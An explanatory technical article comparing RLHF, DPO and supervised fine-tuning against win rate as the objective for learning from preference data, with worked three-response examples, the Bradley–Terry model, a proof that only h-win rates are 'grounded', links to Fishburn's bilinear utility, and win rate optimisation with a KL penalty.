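# Win rate as the ideal objective for learning from preferences, and how RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning compare with it

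## Preference data and the three training methods

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons. A person marks the better of two outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. Language model developers use it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. A pretrained network continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions well, so developers then adjust it. Comparisons suit that job because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves.

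The three methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses. Each minimises or maximises a different quantity, so their training scores can't be used to compare them. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that only a form of win rate respects everything in the data. Win rate is roughly the probability that the model's response beats an opponent's, and they judge training methods by their relation to it.

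### How a preference record arises

A preference record holds a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the winner. To produce one, an experimenter draws a prompt x from some collection, samples one response from a generator and another from a second generator (very often the same language model run twice), shows both to a labeller and stores the verdict. Four probability distributions lie behind the record:

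- the distribution of prompts, p(x)
- the distribution of responses from the first generator, given the prompt
- the distribution of responses from the second generator, given the prompt
- the preference probability, written P(y beats y' | x), which is the chance that a labeller prefers response y to response y' for prompt x

The experimenter chooses the prompts and both generators. The preference probability comes from the labellers, and the experimenter can only estimate it from their individual verdicts. It can take any value between 0 and 1, because labellers disagree with one another and one labeller may be inconsistent when two responses are close in quality. By convention, the probability is 0.5 when a response is compared with itself.

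*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on the GPT-3 language model. The comparison data used about 33,000 prompts, mainly from customers of OpenAI's API, with the rest written by labellers. Most of the responses came from versions of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on human-written answers. The labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and every judgment independent, that rate would mean a labeller preferred the better response with a probability of about 0.84.

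Experimenters have some influence over the preference probability because they choose the labellers and tell them what to look for. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants with a test. They also prioritised helpfulness to the user in training, but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same pair of responses could therefore have different preference probabilities in the training data and the evaluations.

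The form of the question also affects what annotators can express. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, describes several collection interfaces in *Lecture 8*. Some have a button for ties, while others, such as the eight-point scale behind early versions of Anthropic's Claude, force a choice but record its strength. Lambert adds that almost everyone then reduces the answers to chosen and rejected for training. A narrow preference and an overwhelming one therefore produce identical records, and can be distinguished only by the proportion of wins over many records. Some pairs involve no human judgement. In mathematics, for instance, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as the winner.

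*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explicitly separates how often a pair of responses appears from how often one response beats the other. It recovers the preference probability as the share of comparisons between y and y' for prompt x that y won. Changing the generator changes how often pairs appear but not this share. If a pair never appears, the share is undefined, and a trained model's behavior on that pair depends on extrapolation.

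### Win rate, anchor and reference model

Win rate needs an opponent. The anchor is the distribution of responses that the model is up against: another model, an earlier version of the same one, or a fixed set of human answers. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and q(y' | x) for the anchor's probability of y'. Then

win rate = Σ p(x) · π(y | x) · q(y' | x) · P(y beats y' | x),

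where the sum runs over all prompts x and all responses y and y'. In words: draw a prompt, let the model and the anchor each answer it, ask a labeller to choose, and record how often the model wins in the long run.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the anchor, the model it is measured against. Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-size GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt to put it into an instruction-following mode, labellers preferred the same InstructGPT model's outputs only 71% of the time.

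The average preference of a response y is the probability that y is preferred to an anchor response, averaged over the anchor's responses. The win rate for a prompt is the sum of these average preferences, each weighted by the model's probability of giving that response. Training can therefore raise the win rate only by moving the model's probability towards responses with a higher average preference.

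The reference model is the model from which training starts, and many methods penalise departures from it. Developers often use one distribution as both the reference model and the opponent, which makes the two easy to confuse, but they can be different. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out an objective from Azar and colleagues that gives them separate symbols. The objective is to maximise the model's win rate against a fixed opponent μ, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model.

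The usual yardstick for straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

summed over responses y, with π_ref for the reference model. This is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over responses that the trained model produces. It equals zero when the models coincide and grows large when the trained model often gives responses that the reference model hardly ever gives. The order matters, since KL(π_ref ‖ π) is in general a different number. A KL penalty is this divergence times a constant β, which sets the price of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it in RLHF. A learned scoring function is accurate only near the responses on which developers fitted it, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a handful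 of high-scoring answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

For a prompt with a thousand possible responses there are nearly half a million pairs, and no one will label them all. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, cuts the problem down by assuming that each response has a single score r and that only the difference in scores matters:

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

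Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the differences and the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong because the preference probabilities for some pairs of responses determine those for others. Under this assumption, the odds that y beats y', P/(1 − P), equal e raised to the difference in their scores. Score differences add along a chain of responses, so the odds multiply. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 1.5 and 2.333, and their product is 3.5, so A must beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or about 0.778.

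Preferences collected from real labellers are not guaranteed to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert points out that human preferences drift over time, depend on framing and, for complex material, can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model is sure to fit when the winning and losing responses are drawn independently of each other given the prompt, as when a developer draws winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one. They also prove a partial converse, that any preference probabilities of Bradley–Terry form could have come from data of this kind.

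The model can still be fitted to data that violate its assumptions, but its predictions will not match the data. Suppose labellers still prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, but split evenly between A and C. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe the standard fit. Each comparison contributes a residual, the observed result minus the predicted one, and the scores are adjusted until each response's residuals sum to zero. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the fitted model predicts 0.5 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. Each prediction is off by 0.1, and A and B get equal scores although labellers prefer A to B.

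The numbers would change if some pairs appeared more often than others. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest in KL divergence to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fitted scores depend on the experimenter's choice of generators, even though that choice doesn't affect anyone's preferences.

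### RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning

RLHF trains in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model on the preference records, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption. This network takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score minus a KL penalty. This second stage needs prompts but no new labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts. It also needs a lot of memory, because PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm, keeps four models in memory at once: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates expected reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

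DPO trains the language model directly on the same preference records, without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. For each record, the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to reach the same optimum as RLHF with an ordinary classification loss. In effect, it fits a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model.

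SFT normally trains a language model to imitate demonstrations of good answers by raising the probability of each word in them. To apply it to preference data, the developer keeps the prompt and the winning response and discards the losing one. The loss involves neither a reward model nor a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use this procedure before DPO when a public dataset comes without the model that wrote its responses. The model fine-tuned on the winning responses then stands in for the missing one as DPO's reference model.

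### An example with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, again A, B and C but with new probabilities. The reference model gives A with probability 0.1, B with 0.5 and C with 0.4, and also serves as the anchor. Labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.6. The preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so the odds of A over C are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, and A beats C with probability 13.5/14.5, or 0.931. The best response is thus the one the reference model gives least often, which is when preference training is most useful. Because the preferences fit Bradley–Terry, any difference between the methods in this example must have a cause other than a failure of that assumption.

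If the reference model writes both responses in every record, a thousand records will contain on average 400 comparisons of B with C, 100 of A with B and 80 of A with C. The remaining 420 compare a response with itself and carry no information, though real responses are long and seldom repeat exactly. Most of the useful records therefore compare the two weaker responses.

The average preference of A against the anchor is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931 = 0.872. The average for B is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.500, and for C it is 0.1 × 0.069 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.407.

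| Response | Reference model's probability | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.407 |

Weighting the average preferences by the reference model's own probabilities gives its win rate against itself: 0.1 × 0.872 + 0.5 × 0.500 + 0.4 × 0.407 = 0.5. Any model's win rate against itself is exactly 0.5, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. When both responses come from the same distribution, "y against y'" is as likely as "y' against y", and the two preference probabilities add up to 1.

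The win rate against this anchor also has an upper limit of 0.872, however good the model's training. A model that gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c has a win rate of 0.872a + 0.500b + 0.407c. Since a, b and c are non-negative and sum to 1, this is a weighted average and cannot exceed the largest of the three numbers. Only a model that always answers A reaches the limit. Of the missing 0.128, 0.05 comes from ties, because the anchor itself gives A a tenth of the time. Another 0.05 comes from labellers sometimes preferring B to A, and the remaining 0.028 comes from the rare cases where they prefer C to A.

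To reach the highest possible win rate, the model has to move far from the reference model. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of "always A" from the reference model is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. A model that stops partway, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has a win rate of 0.668 at a divergence of 0.51. It achieves 45% of the possible gain in win rate with 22% of the divergence.

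## Choosing the measure and the argument for win rate

Researchers have judged preference-trained models by their win rate, by the average score a reward model gives them, by the share of stored pairs they order correctly, and by their loss on held-out records. These measures can rank the same two models differently. Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for a measure and prove that only the family of h-win rates meets both. An h-win rate is a win rate that applies a strictly increasing function h to each preference probability before averaging.

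### The two conditions

Zhang and Ranganath treat an evaluation as a function φ that takes a model, an anchor, a distribution of prompts and the preference probabilities, and returns one number. They call φ "grounded" in the preference data if it is both preference-consistent and prevalence-consistent.

Preference-consistency concerns the case where there is one prompt x, the model always gives response y, and the anchor always gives response y'. In this case, φ must equal h(P(y beats y' | x)), where h is a strictly increasing function that is the same for every prompt and pair of responses. A higher preference probability therefore always means a higher score. A measure that fails this condition can give a high score to a model whose only response is the one people like less.

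Prevalence-consistency deals with mixtures. Suppose a model works by choosing at random between two other models, using π₁ with probability a and π₂ with probability b = 1 − a. Its score must be the same mixture of their scores:

φ(aπ₁ + bπ₂) = aφ(π₁) + bφ(π₂).

The same rule must hold when the experimenter mixes two sets of prompts, and when the anchor is a mixture of two opponents. In other words, φ must be linear in the model, in the prompts and in the anchor. Zhang and Ranganath describe a different fault for each failure:

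- If φ is not linear in the model, it weights preferences by something other than how often the model gives each response.
- If φ is not linear in the prompts, it does not reflect the prompts the experimenter chose.
- If φ is not linear in the anchor, it does not compare the model with the chosen opponent.

### The proof of Proposition 3.3

Zhang and Ranganath prove in Proposition 3.3 that φ meets both conditions if and only if it is an h-win rate. The proof builds every score from single-response comparisons. In the three-response example, suppose the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the anchor gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4.

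1. Preference-consistency fixes the score of "always A" against each single response. It is h(0.5) against "always A", h(0.9) against "always B" and h(0.931) against "always C".
2. The anchor is a mixture of those three opponents, so linearity in the anchor gives "always A" a score of 0.1·h(0.5) + 0.5·h(0.9) + 0.4·h(0.931). The same step gives scores for "always B" and "always C".
3. The model is a mixture of "always A", "always B" and "always C", so linearity in the model weights their scores by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
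4. If there are more prompts, the first three steps apply to each prompt separately, because a model's mixing proportions differ from prompt to prompt. Linearity in the prompts then averages the results with weights p(x).

The outcome is

φ = Σ p(x) · π(y | x) · q(y' | x) · h(P(y beats y' | x)),

which is the win rate formula with h around the preference probability. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the example gives 0.668, the plain win rate of this model. The converse is easy to check, since a sum of this form is linear in p, in π and in q, and reduces to a single h(P) when each of them puts all its weight on one item.

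Zhang and Ranganath write out the case of two-way mixtures and extend it to any discrete distribution. That covers text, because a finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many responses. The proof is short because the conditions are already close to the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the conditions.

### What the function h changes

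The proposition requires only that h be strictly increasing. A linear h, such as h(P) = 2P − 1, which gives the margin of wins over losses, changes models' scores but not their ranking. A curved h can change the ranking because it stretches some differences between preference probabilities and shrinks others.

Plain win rate treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 as equal gains of 0.4. With the natural logarithm of win rate, the first rise is worth 1.61 and the second 0.59, so raising a low win rate counts for more than raising an even one by the same amount.

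In the three-response example, a model that always answers B has a plain win rate of 0.500, and one that answers A a quarter of the time and C otherwise has a plain win rate of 0.523. Their log-win rates are −0.781 and −0.790, so the ranking reverses. The labellers, the prompt and the anchor are the same in both calculations, and the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Both scores are grounded by Zhang and Ranganath's definition, and the proposition gives no reason to prefer either.

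The function h also has to act on each preference probability before any averaging. If a developer instead takes the log of a model's win rate on each prompt and then averages over prompts, the measure is not linear in the model. For example, an equal mixture of two models with win rates of 0.2 and 0.8 on a prompt has a win rate of 0.5, whose log is −0.69, while the average of the two separate logs is −0.92.

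The log-odds of the overall win rate breaks the definition because it is not linear, but it ranks models exactly as the win rate does against the same anchor. The proposition therefore rules out somewhat more than it needs to for someone who only wants to know which model is better.

### Ranking accuracy and validation loss

Ranking accuracy is the share of stored pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most state-of-the-art preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common datasets. Zhang and Ranganath, who co-wrote that paper, later classed the measure as ungrounded, because a model may rarely produce the responses in the stored pairs.

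The effect of length illustrates the problem. On one validation set, four public chat models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. Preferred responses are usually longer, and longer responses get lower probabilities whatever their quality. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the accuracies rose to 53% or 54%. They point out, however, that there is no clear way to sample from the adjusted probabilities, so the corrected measure describes a distribution that the model doesn't use to write answers.

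Validation loss has related faults. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the average negative log probability the model gives to held-out winning responses. The table compares two models on the three-response example, using the 580 expected comparisons between different responses as the stored data.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Win rate | Ranking accuracy | Fine-tuning loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
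| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33* | 0.596 | 70% | 1.10 |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.784 | 56% | 1.90 |

*With B very slightly more likely than C, a difference too small to show.

The model with the higher win rate has worse ranking accuracy and a worse fine-tuning loss. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the probabilities, so the nearly uniform model gets a perfect score even though its probabilities barely differ. The other model scores lower because it ranks C above B, although it rarely produces either. Its fine-tuning loss is high because it gives B little probability, and B wins more of the stored comparisons than A or C does. "Always A", which has the highest attainable win rate, has an infinite loss because it gives some held-out winners zero probability.

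Ranking accuracy and fine-tuning loss both fail the condition of linearity in the model. Ranking accuracy jumps when two probabilities cross, and fine-tuning loss takes a logarithm of the model's probability. DPO's validation loss fails too, because it averages over stored pairs instead of the model's own responses. Zhang and Ranganath note that drawing new pairs from the model and the anchor would not fully fix this, because the loss on each pair also depends on the trained model's probabilities and so isn't a fixed function of the preference probability.

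A measure that fails the conditions can still be useful as a rough signal. Chen and colleagues observed that ranking accuracy and win rate are positively correlated early in training, while the model is close to the reference model, but become negatively correlated once the model has moved far enough away. They explicitly do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality; they studied it because it had motivated the design of many training algorithms.

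### Average reward

Average reward is much closer to an h-win rate. It is the sum of p(x) · π(y | x) · r(x, y), where r is the score from a reward model, so it is linear in both the prompt distribution p and the model π. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, differences in score are log-odds, so subtracting the anchor's average reward from the model's gives an h-win rate with h as the logit, log[P/(1 − P)]. If the anchor is fixed, its average reward is a constant, and subtracting it does not change the ranking of models.

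Without that assumption, average reward can fail preference-consistency. In the earlier example of preferences that do not fit Bradley–Terry, A and B had equal fitted scores, both 0.405 above C's. So A has the same reward as B, which it beats 60% of the time, and 0.405 more than C, which it only ties. No increasing h can map 0.6 to 0 and 0.5 to 0.405.

A perfect Bradley–Terry fit removes this fault, but average reward is then a logit-win rate, which can rank models differently from plain win rate.

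### What single labels can estimate

Plain win rate has a practical advantage over the rest of the family that is not part of the proof: a developer can estimate it from one label per pair of responses. The label is 1 if the model's response wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected value is the pair's preference probability. The average label over fresh pairs of responses from the model and the anchor is therefore an unbiased estimate of plain win rate, even if no pair appears twice and nobody knows the preference probability of any single pair.

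The same procedure doesn't work for a curved h. Applying h to a label gives only h(0) or h(1), so the expected value is h(0) + [h(1) − h(0)] · P. This is linear in P, so the developer has only measured plain win rate on another scale. For the log and the logit, the result isn't finite, because h(0) is minus infinity.

To estimate any other h-win rate, the developer needs information about P itself, which repeated labels can sometimes provide. Two independent verdicts on the same pair both favour the model's response with probability P², so they give an unbiased estimate when h(P) = P². With k verdicts per pair, an unbiased estimate exists only if h is a polynomial of degree k or less, which rules out the log and the logit for any fixed k. The usual alternative is to train a model to predict P, but that model's errors then affect the score.

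Public data seldom contain the repeated labels for the same pair. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the vast majority of datasets either had one rater per pair or released only the aggregated verdict. They also warned against treating a single favourable verdict as a preference probability of 1. Calculating a logit-win rate that way would treat every close call as unanimous.

Some recent papers use this property of plain win rate. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a training method that samples several responses from the current model and scores each by its wins minus its losses against the others. It proves that this score, averaged over the other responses, is an unbiased estimate of the response's margin against the current model, so training needs comparisons but no reward values. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) likewise notes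 that a pairwise win rate can be recovered without the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the data determine the preference probability for the pairs that matter to the evaluation.

If "grounded in the data" means that a measure can be calculated from the kind of data usually recorded, the description fits plain win rate better than related measures. Zhang and Ranganath's definition takes the preference probabilities as given and does not make this distinction.

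### What linearity excludes

Linearity gives Proposition 3.3 most of its strength. Preference-consistency alone only determines how to compare fixed responses, and few people would disagree about those comparisons. Linearity also determines how to combine the comparisons, which rules out several measures that a developer might reasonably want.

Win rate does not measure worst-case performance. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and one model has win rates of 0.95 and 0.30 on them while another has 0.60 on both. The first model has the higher average, 0.625 against 0.60, but a developer of a medical assistant may prefer the second. The developer can give difficult prompts more weight through p(x), but must know in advance which prompts will be difficult. A worst-case measure depends on whichever prompt each model does worst on, so it cannot be linear in the prompts.

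An h-win rate can capture only some forms of risk aversion. A log-shaped h, for example, penalises heavy defeats in individual comparisons. But the average quality of a model's worst 5% of responses is not an h-win rate, because whether a response falls in that 5% depends on the model's other possible responses.

A linear objective gives no value to diversity. If two jokes have the same average preference, a model that always tells one of them scores the same as a model that alternates between them. If one joke is slightly better, a model that tells it every time scores highest.

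Variety can still raise the win rate of a system that samples more than one response from a model. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses and shows the user the one that a scorer ranks highest. In the three-response example, a model that gives A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8 has a win rate of 0.5, the same as "always B". With two draws and a perfect scorer, the varied model's users see A 36% of the time and its win rate rises to 0.574, while "always B" stays at 0.5. Win rate is still linear in the probabilities of the responses users see, but best-of-N sampling makes those probabilities a nonlinear function of the model's own. Developers should therefore evaluate the system in the form people will use.

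Zhang and Ranganath defend linearity by arguing that a measure should weight each preference by how often the situation arises. That is a good objection to ranking accuracy, which ignores how often the model gives the stored responses. It is a weaker objection to worst-case win rate or a bonus for variety, because a developer would calculate both from the model's true response probabilities, so both depend on prevalence without being averages. The case for averaging is that the result is easy to interpret as the share of contests the model can expect to win.

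### Fishburn's bilinear utility

Decision theorists reached nearly the same formula by another route. Peter Fishburn developed a theory of choice between lotteries in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982), though Fishburn himself credits Kreweras with first describing the representation in 1961. As Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, present it, the theory gives a number u(a, b) to each pair of outcomes and extends it to lotteries p and q by

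u(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · u(a, b).

A person prefers lottery p to lottery q when u(p, q) is positive, and swapping the lotteries reverses the sign. For one prompt, a model p and an anchor q are lotteries over responses. Setting u(a, b) = 2P(a beats b) − 1 for single responses makes u(p, q) positive exactly when the model's win rate over the anchor is above 0.5. The function u is bilinear, meaning linear in each lottery separately, so its values for pairs of single outcomes determine its value for any pair of lotteries, as *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) points out. Zhang and Ranganath's proof relies on the same fact.

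Fishburn's theory drops two assumptions of ordinary expected utility, transitivity and independence. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, but Fishburn argues that reasonable people sometimes sincerely hold them. A bilinear utility can represent such preferences, as can a win rate. Independence means that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a coin toss between p and any third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r. People systematically violate this assumption in experiments, most famously in the Allais paradox. If u(a, b) is the difference between separate values of a and b, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. The corresponding case in preference learning is a Bradley–Terry model scored by average reward.

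This history makes linearity look less arbitrary. Brandl and Brandt prove that a person's preferences between lotteries have a bilinear representation if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

- continuity: small changes to the lotteries do not reverse a strict preference
- convexity: mixing lotteries preserves preferences, so a mixture of two lotteries that both beat r also beats r
- symmetry: a technical condition, which Fishburn explains as the strength of preference for p over q being equal and opposite to that for q over p

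Fishburn derives bilinearity from conditions on choices, whereas Zhang and Ranganath make it part of the definition. Some h-win rates also differ from Fishburn's measure because they are not symmetric in his sense. With h = log, the reference model in the three-response example scores −0.807 against itself, below the −0.693 that a guaranteed tie would give.

Convexity raises the problem of variety again. Brandl and Brandt illustrate their theory with delegates who divide a budget between four departments, and they acknowledge that their assumptions leave out diminishing returns and departments that complement each other. A lottery avoids this difficulty because only one of its outcomes occurs. Asking a model one question and reading one answer is like a lottery in this respect, but a user who asks for ten product names needs them to differ from one another, which is closer to the delegates'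 situation.

### Grounded in the data and good for the user

A measure can be fully consistent with the preference data and still be a poor guide to what helps people. If labellers cannot check technical answers and choose the more confident of two, a model that sounds more confident will have a higher win rate, whether or not its answers are right.

Comparison data also leave out how much better or worse one response is than the other. If nine people in ten slightly prefer a response, the preference probability is 0.9 whether the tenth finds it slightly worse or is seriously harmed by it. An h-win rate is also the same in both cases, since it depends on the responses only through that probability. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* proves the related result that, when rewards are random, the policy with the best win rate can have a lower average reward than another policy.

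Zhang and Ranganath can reply to such examples that they call h-win rate the relevant evaluation only "without additional assumptions". They say that other ideas of a good model either fail to evaluate the model, fail to respect the preference data or rest on outside assumptions. A developer who checks facts, or who counts an injury as worse than an annoyance, adds information that the comparisons do not contain. The developer may be right to add this information but should disclose having done it.

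The reply is convincing for truthfulness and harm, but less so for worst-case performance and variety, where the developer adds no facts about the responses and only combines the same probabilities differently. Averaging is also a way of combining them, and no number of comparisons could show that it is the right one. Comparisons couldn't settle the choice between plain win rate and log-win rate either. Zhang and Ranganath's heading, "Win Rate is the Only Evaluation that can Matter", is therefore stronger than what their proposition establishes, which is that anyone who accepts averaging over prompts, responses and opponents has to use some form of win rate.

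## Writing win rate as a training objective

If h-win rate is the right measure of a model, the most direct way to train one is to maximise it. Zhang and Ranganath call this win rate optimization, or WRO. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π_θ for the model they produce. The objective is

O(θ) = Σ p(x) · π_θ(y | x) · q(y' | x) · h(P(y beats y' | x)).

This is the formula for the measure, with the model's dependence on θ made explicit. The anchor q stays fixed during training, because training it too would turn the problem into a game.

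### The policy gradient

Training by gradient ascent requires the derivative of O with respect to θ. A response is a string of discrete words, so a small change in θ changes the probability of each response rather than its wording. For a given pair of responses, the preference probability doesn't depend on θ, so the derivative acts only on π_θ.

For a single prompt, write g(y) for the average of h(P(y beats y')) over the anchor's responses. With h = identity, g(y) is the average preference. The derivative of the objective is then Σ g(y) · ∇π_θ(y), summed over every possible response, and no computer can carry out that sum for real text. The identity ∇π = π · ∇log π turns it into an average over responses that the model itself produces:

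The gradient of the objective, ∇O, is the average of h(P(y beats y' | x)) · ∇log π_θ(y | x), where x is drawn from the prompts, y from the model and y' from the anchor.

Statisticians call this the score-function gradient, and reinforcement learning researchers call it the policy gradient. A developer can estimate it from samples:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample one response from the current model and one from the anchor.
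3. Obtain the probability that the model's response beats the anchor's, and apply h.
4. Subtract a baseline, a number that doesn't depend on the model's response.
5. If the result is positive, raise the log-probability of the model's response in proportion to it. If it is negative, lower it.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words or word fragments, so the single number from step 4 pushes all of them in the same direction. The anchor's response serves only as the opponent, and the update doesn't directly change its probability.

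Step 3 usually relies on a trained preference model, because asking a person at every update would be too slow. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then refining it on human comparisons. In their experiments, Zhang and Ranganath use a language model fine-tuned to output "A" or "B" to indicate the better of two candidates. They run it twice on each pair, with the order swapped, and average the results to cancel out any bias towards the first candidate. To reduce computation, they also mention training a network to predict g(y) directly, so that training then needs no samples from the anchor.

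### What the baseline does

Without a baseline, training on plain win rate pushes up the probability of every sampled response, since a preference probability is never negative. Good responses gain on bad ones only because they are pushed up more. Munos and colleagues subtract 1/2, the preference probability of a response against itself, and point out that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It is unchanged because the model's probabilities always sum to 1, which makes ∇log π_θ(y), and any constant multiple of it, average to zero over the model's responses.

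In the three-response example, suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each response and converts the three numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The gradient for a response's number is then its probability times the gap between its average preference and the model's win rate. When training starts from the reference model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the gradient is +0.037 for A, 0 for B and −0.037 for C. A's average preference is far above the model's win rate, but its gradient is the same size as C's because the model produces A only 10% of the time.

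Single draws are much noisier than this. If the model gives B and the anchor gives A, the update lowers B, with a weight of −0.4. If the anchor gives C instead, the update raises B, with a weight of +0.1. The second case is four times as common, so the two cancel over many draws. With one pair per update and exact preference probabilities, the variance of the estimated gradient for A's number is 0.064 without a baseline and 0.011 with a baseline of 1/2. For plain win rate, replacing the preference probability with a single labeller's verdict keeps the expected gradient the same but raises the variance with the baseline to 0.021.

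### Win rate-correspondence and win rate-consistency

Zhang and Ranganath define two properties that a training objective can have. They state both for objectives that are maximised, so for a loss, a lower value counts as better.

An objective O has **win rate-correspondence** if, whenever O(θ) > O(θ'), the model with parameters θ has a higher h-win rate than the model with parameters θ'. Gradient ascent takes many small steps to improve the objective, and with correspondence, each step that succeeds also raises the h-win rate. Correspondence also lets a developer compare checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, by their value on the objective.

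**Win rate-consistency** means that the optimum of the objective has the highest h-win rate that any setting of θ can attain. If an objective lacks this property, even perfect optimisation with unlimited data produces a model with a lower h-win rate than it could have had.

An objective can be win rate-consistent without having the correspondence property. In the three-response example, consider training that maximises the probability of A. Its optimum is "always A", which has the highest attainable win rate, so the objective is win rate-consistent. But it ranks a model with probabilities of 0.30, 0 and 0.70 above one with 0.25, 0.75 and 0, although the first has a win rate of 0.547 and the second 0.593. A developer who used this objective to pick a checkpoint before the end of training could easily pick the wrong one. Correspondence does imply consistency whenever the objective has a single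 optimum, because every other model then scores lower on the objective and must have a lower h-win rate.

Both properties hold trivially for direct win rate optimisation because the objective and the measure are the same function. But they are properties of the exact objective, so an estimate from a few hundred samples can rise while the true win rate falls. Neither property guarantees that training will find the optimum, and in Zhang and Ranganath's runs it often fell well short.

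The guarantee also covers only the h that the developer chose. A training step that raises log-win rate can lower plain win rate, since the two measures sometimes rank models differently. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, however, Zhang and Ranganath prove that every strictly increasing h has the same optimal models, which put all their probability on the highest-scoring responses. This is because a higher score raises the preference probability against every opponent, and so raises h of that probability.

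### Why developers add a KL penalty

The properties above assume that P is the true preference probability. In practice, a preference model estimates P from limited data, so maximising the estimated win rate also favours responses that the preference model mistakenly rates highly. Zhang and Ranganath therefore subtract a penalty, β times the divergence from the reference model, to prevent overfitting to the estimate. The divergences they list include KL, chi-squared and a sum of divergences calculated word by word.

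Like the reward model in RLHF, the estimate is likely to be most accurate for responses close to the reference model's. Munos and colleagues add that a developer may already know the reference model is safe, which is another reason to stay close to it.

Adding a fourth response, D, to the example shows how the penalty protects against errors. The reference model gives D once in a thousand times, and labellers nearly always reject it, but the preference model wrongly estimates its average preference as 0.95. Without a penalty, the model that maximises the estimated win rate always answers D. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal model gives D only about 2% of the time, because the reference model rarely gives it. At β = 0.01, the optimal model gives D about 96% of the time. The penalty therefore helps only if β is large enough relative to the error.

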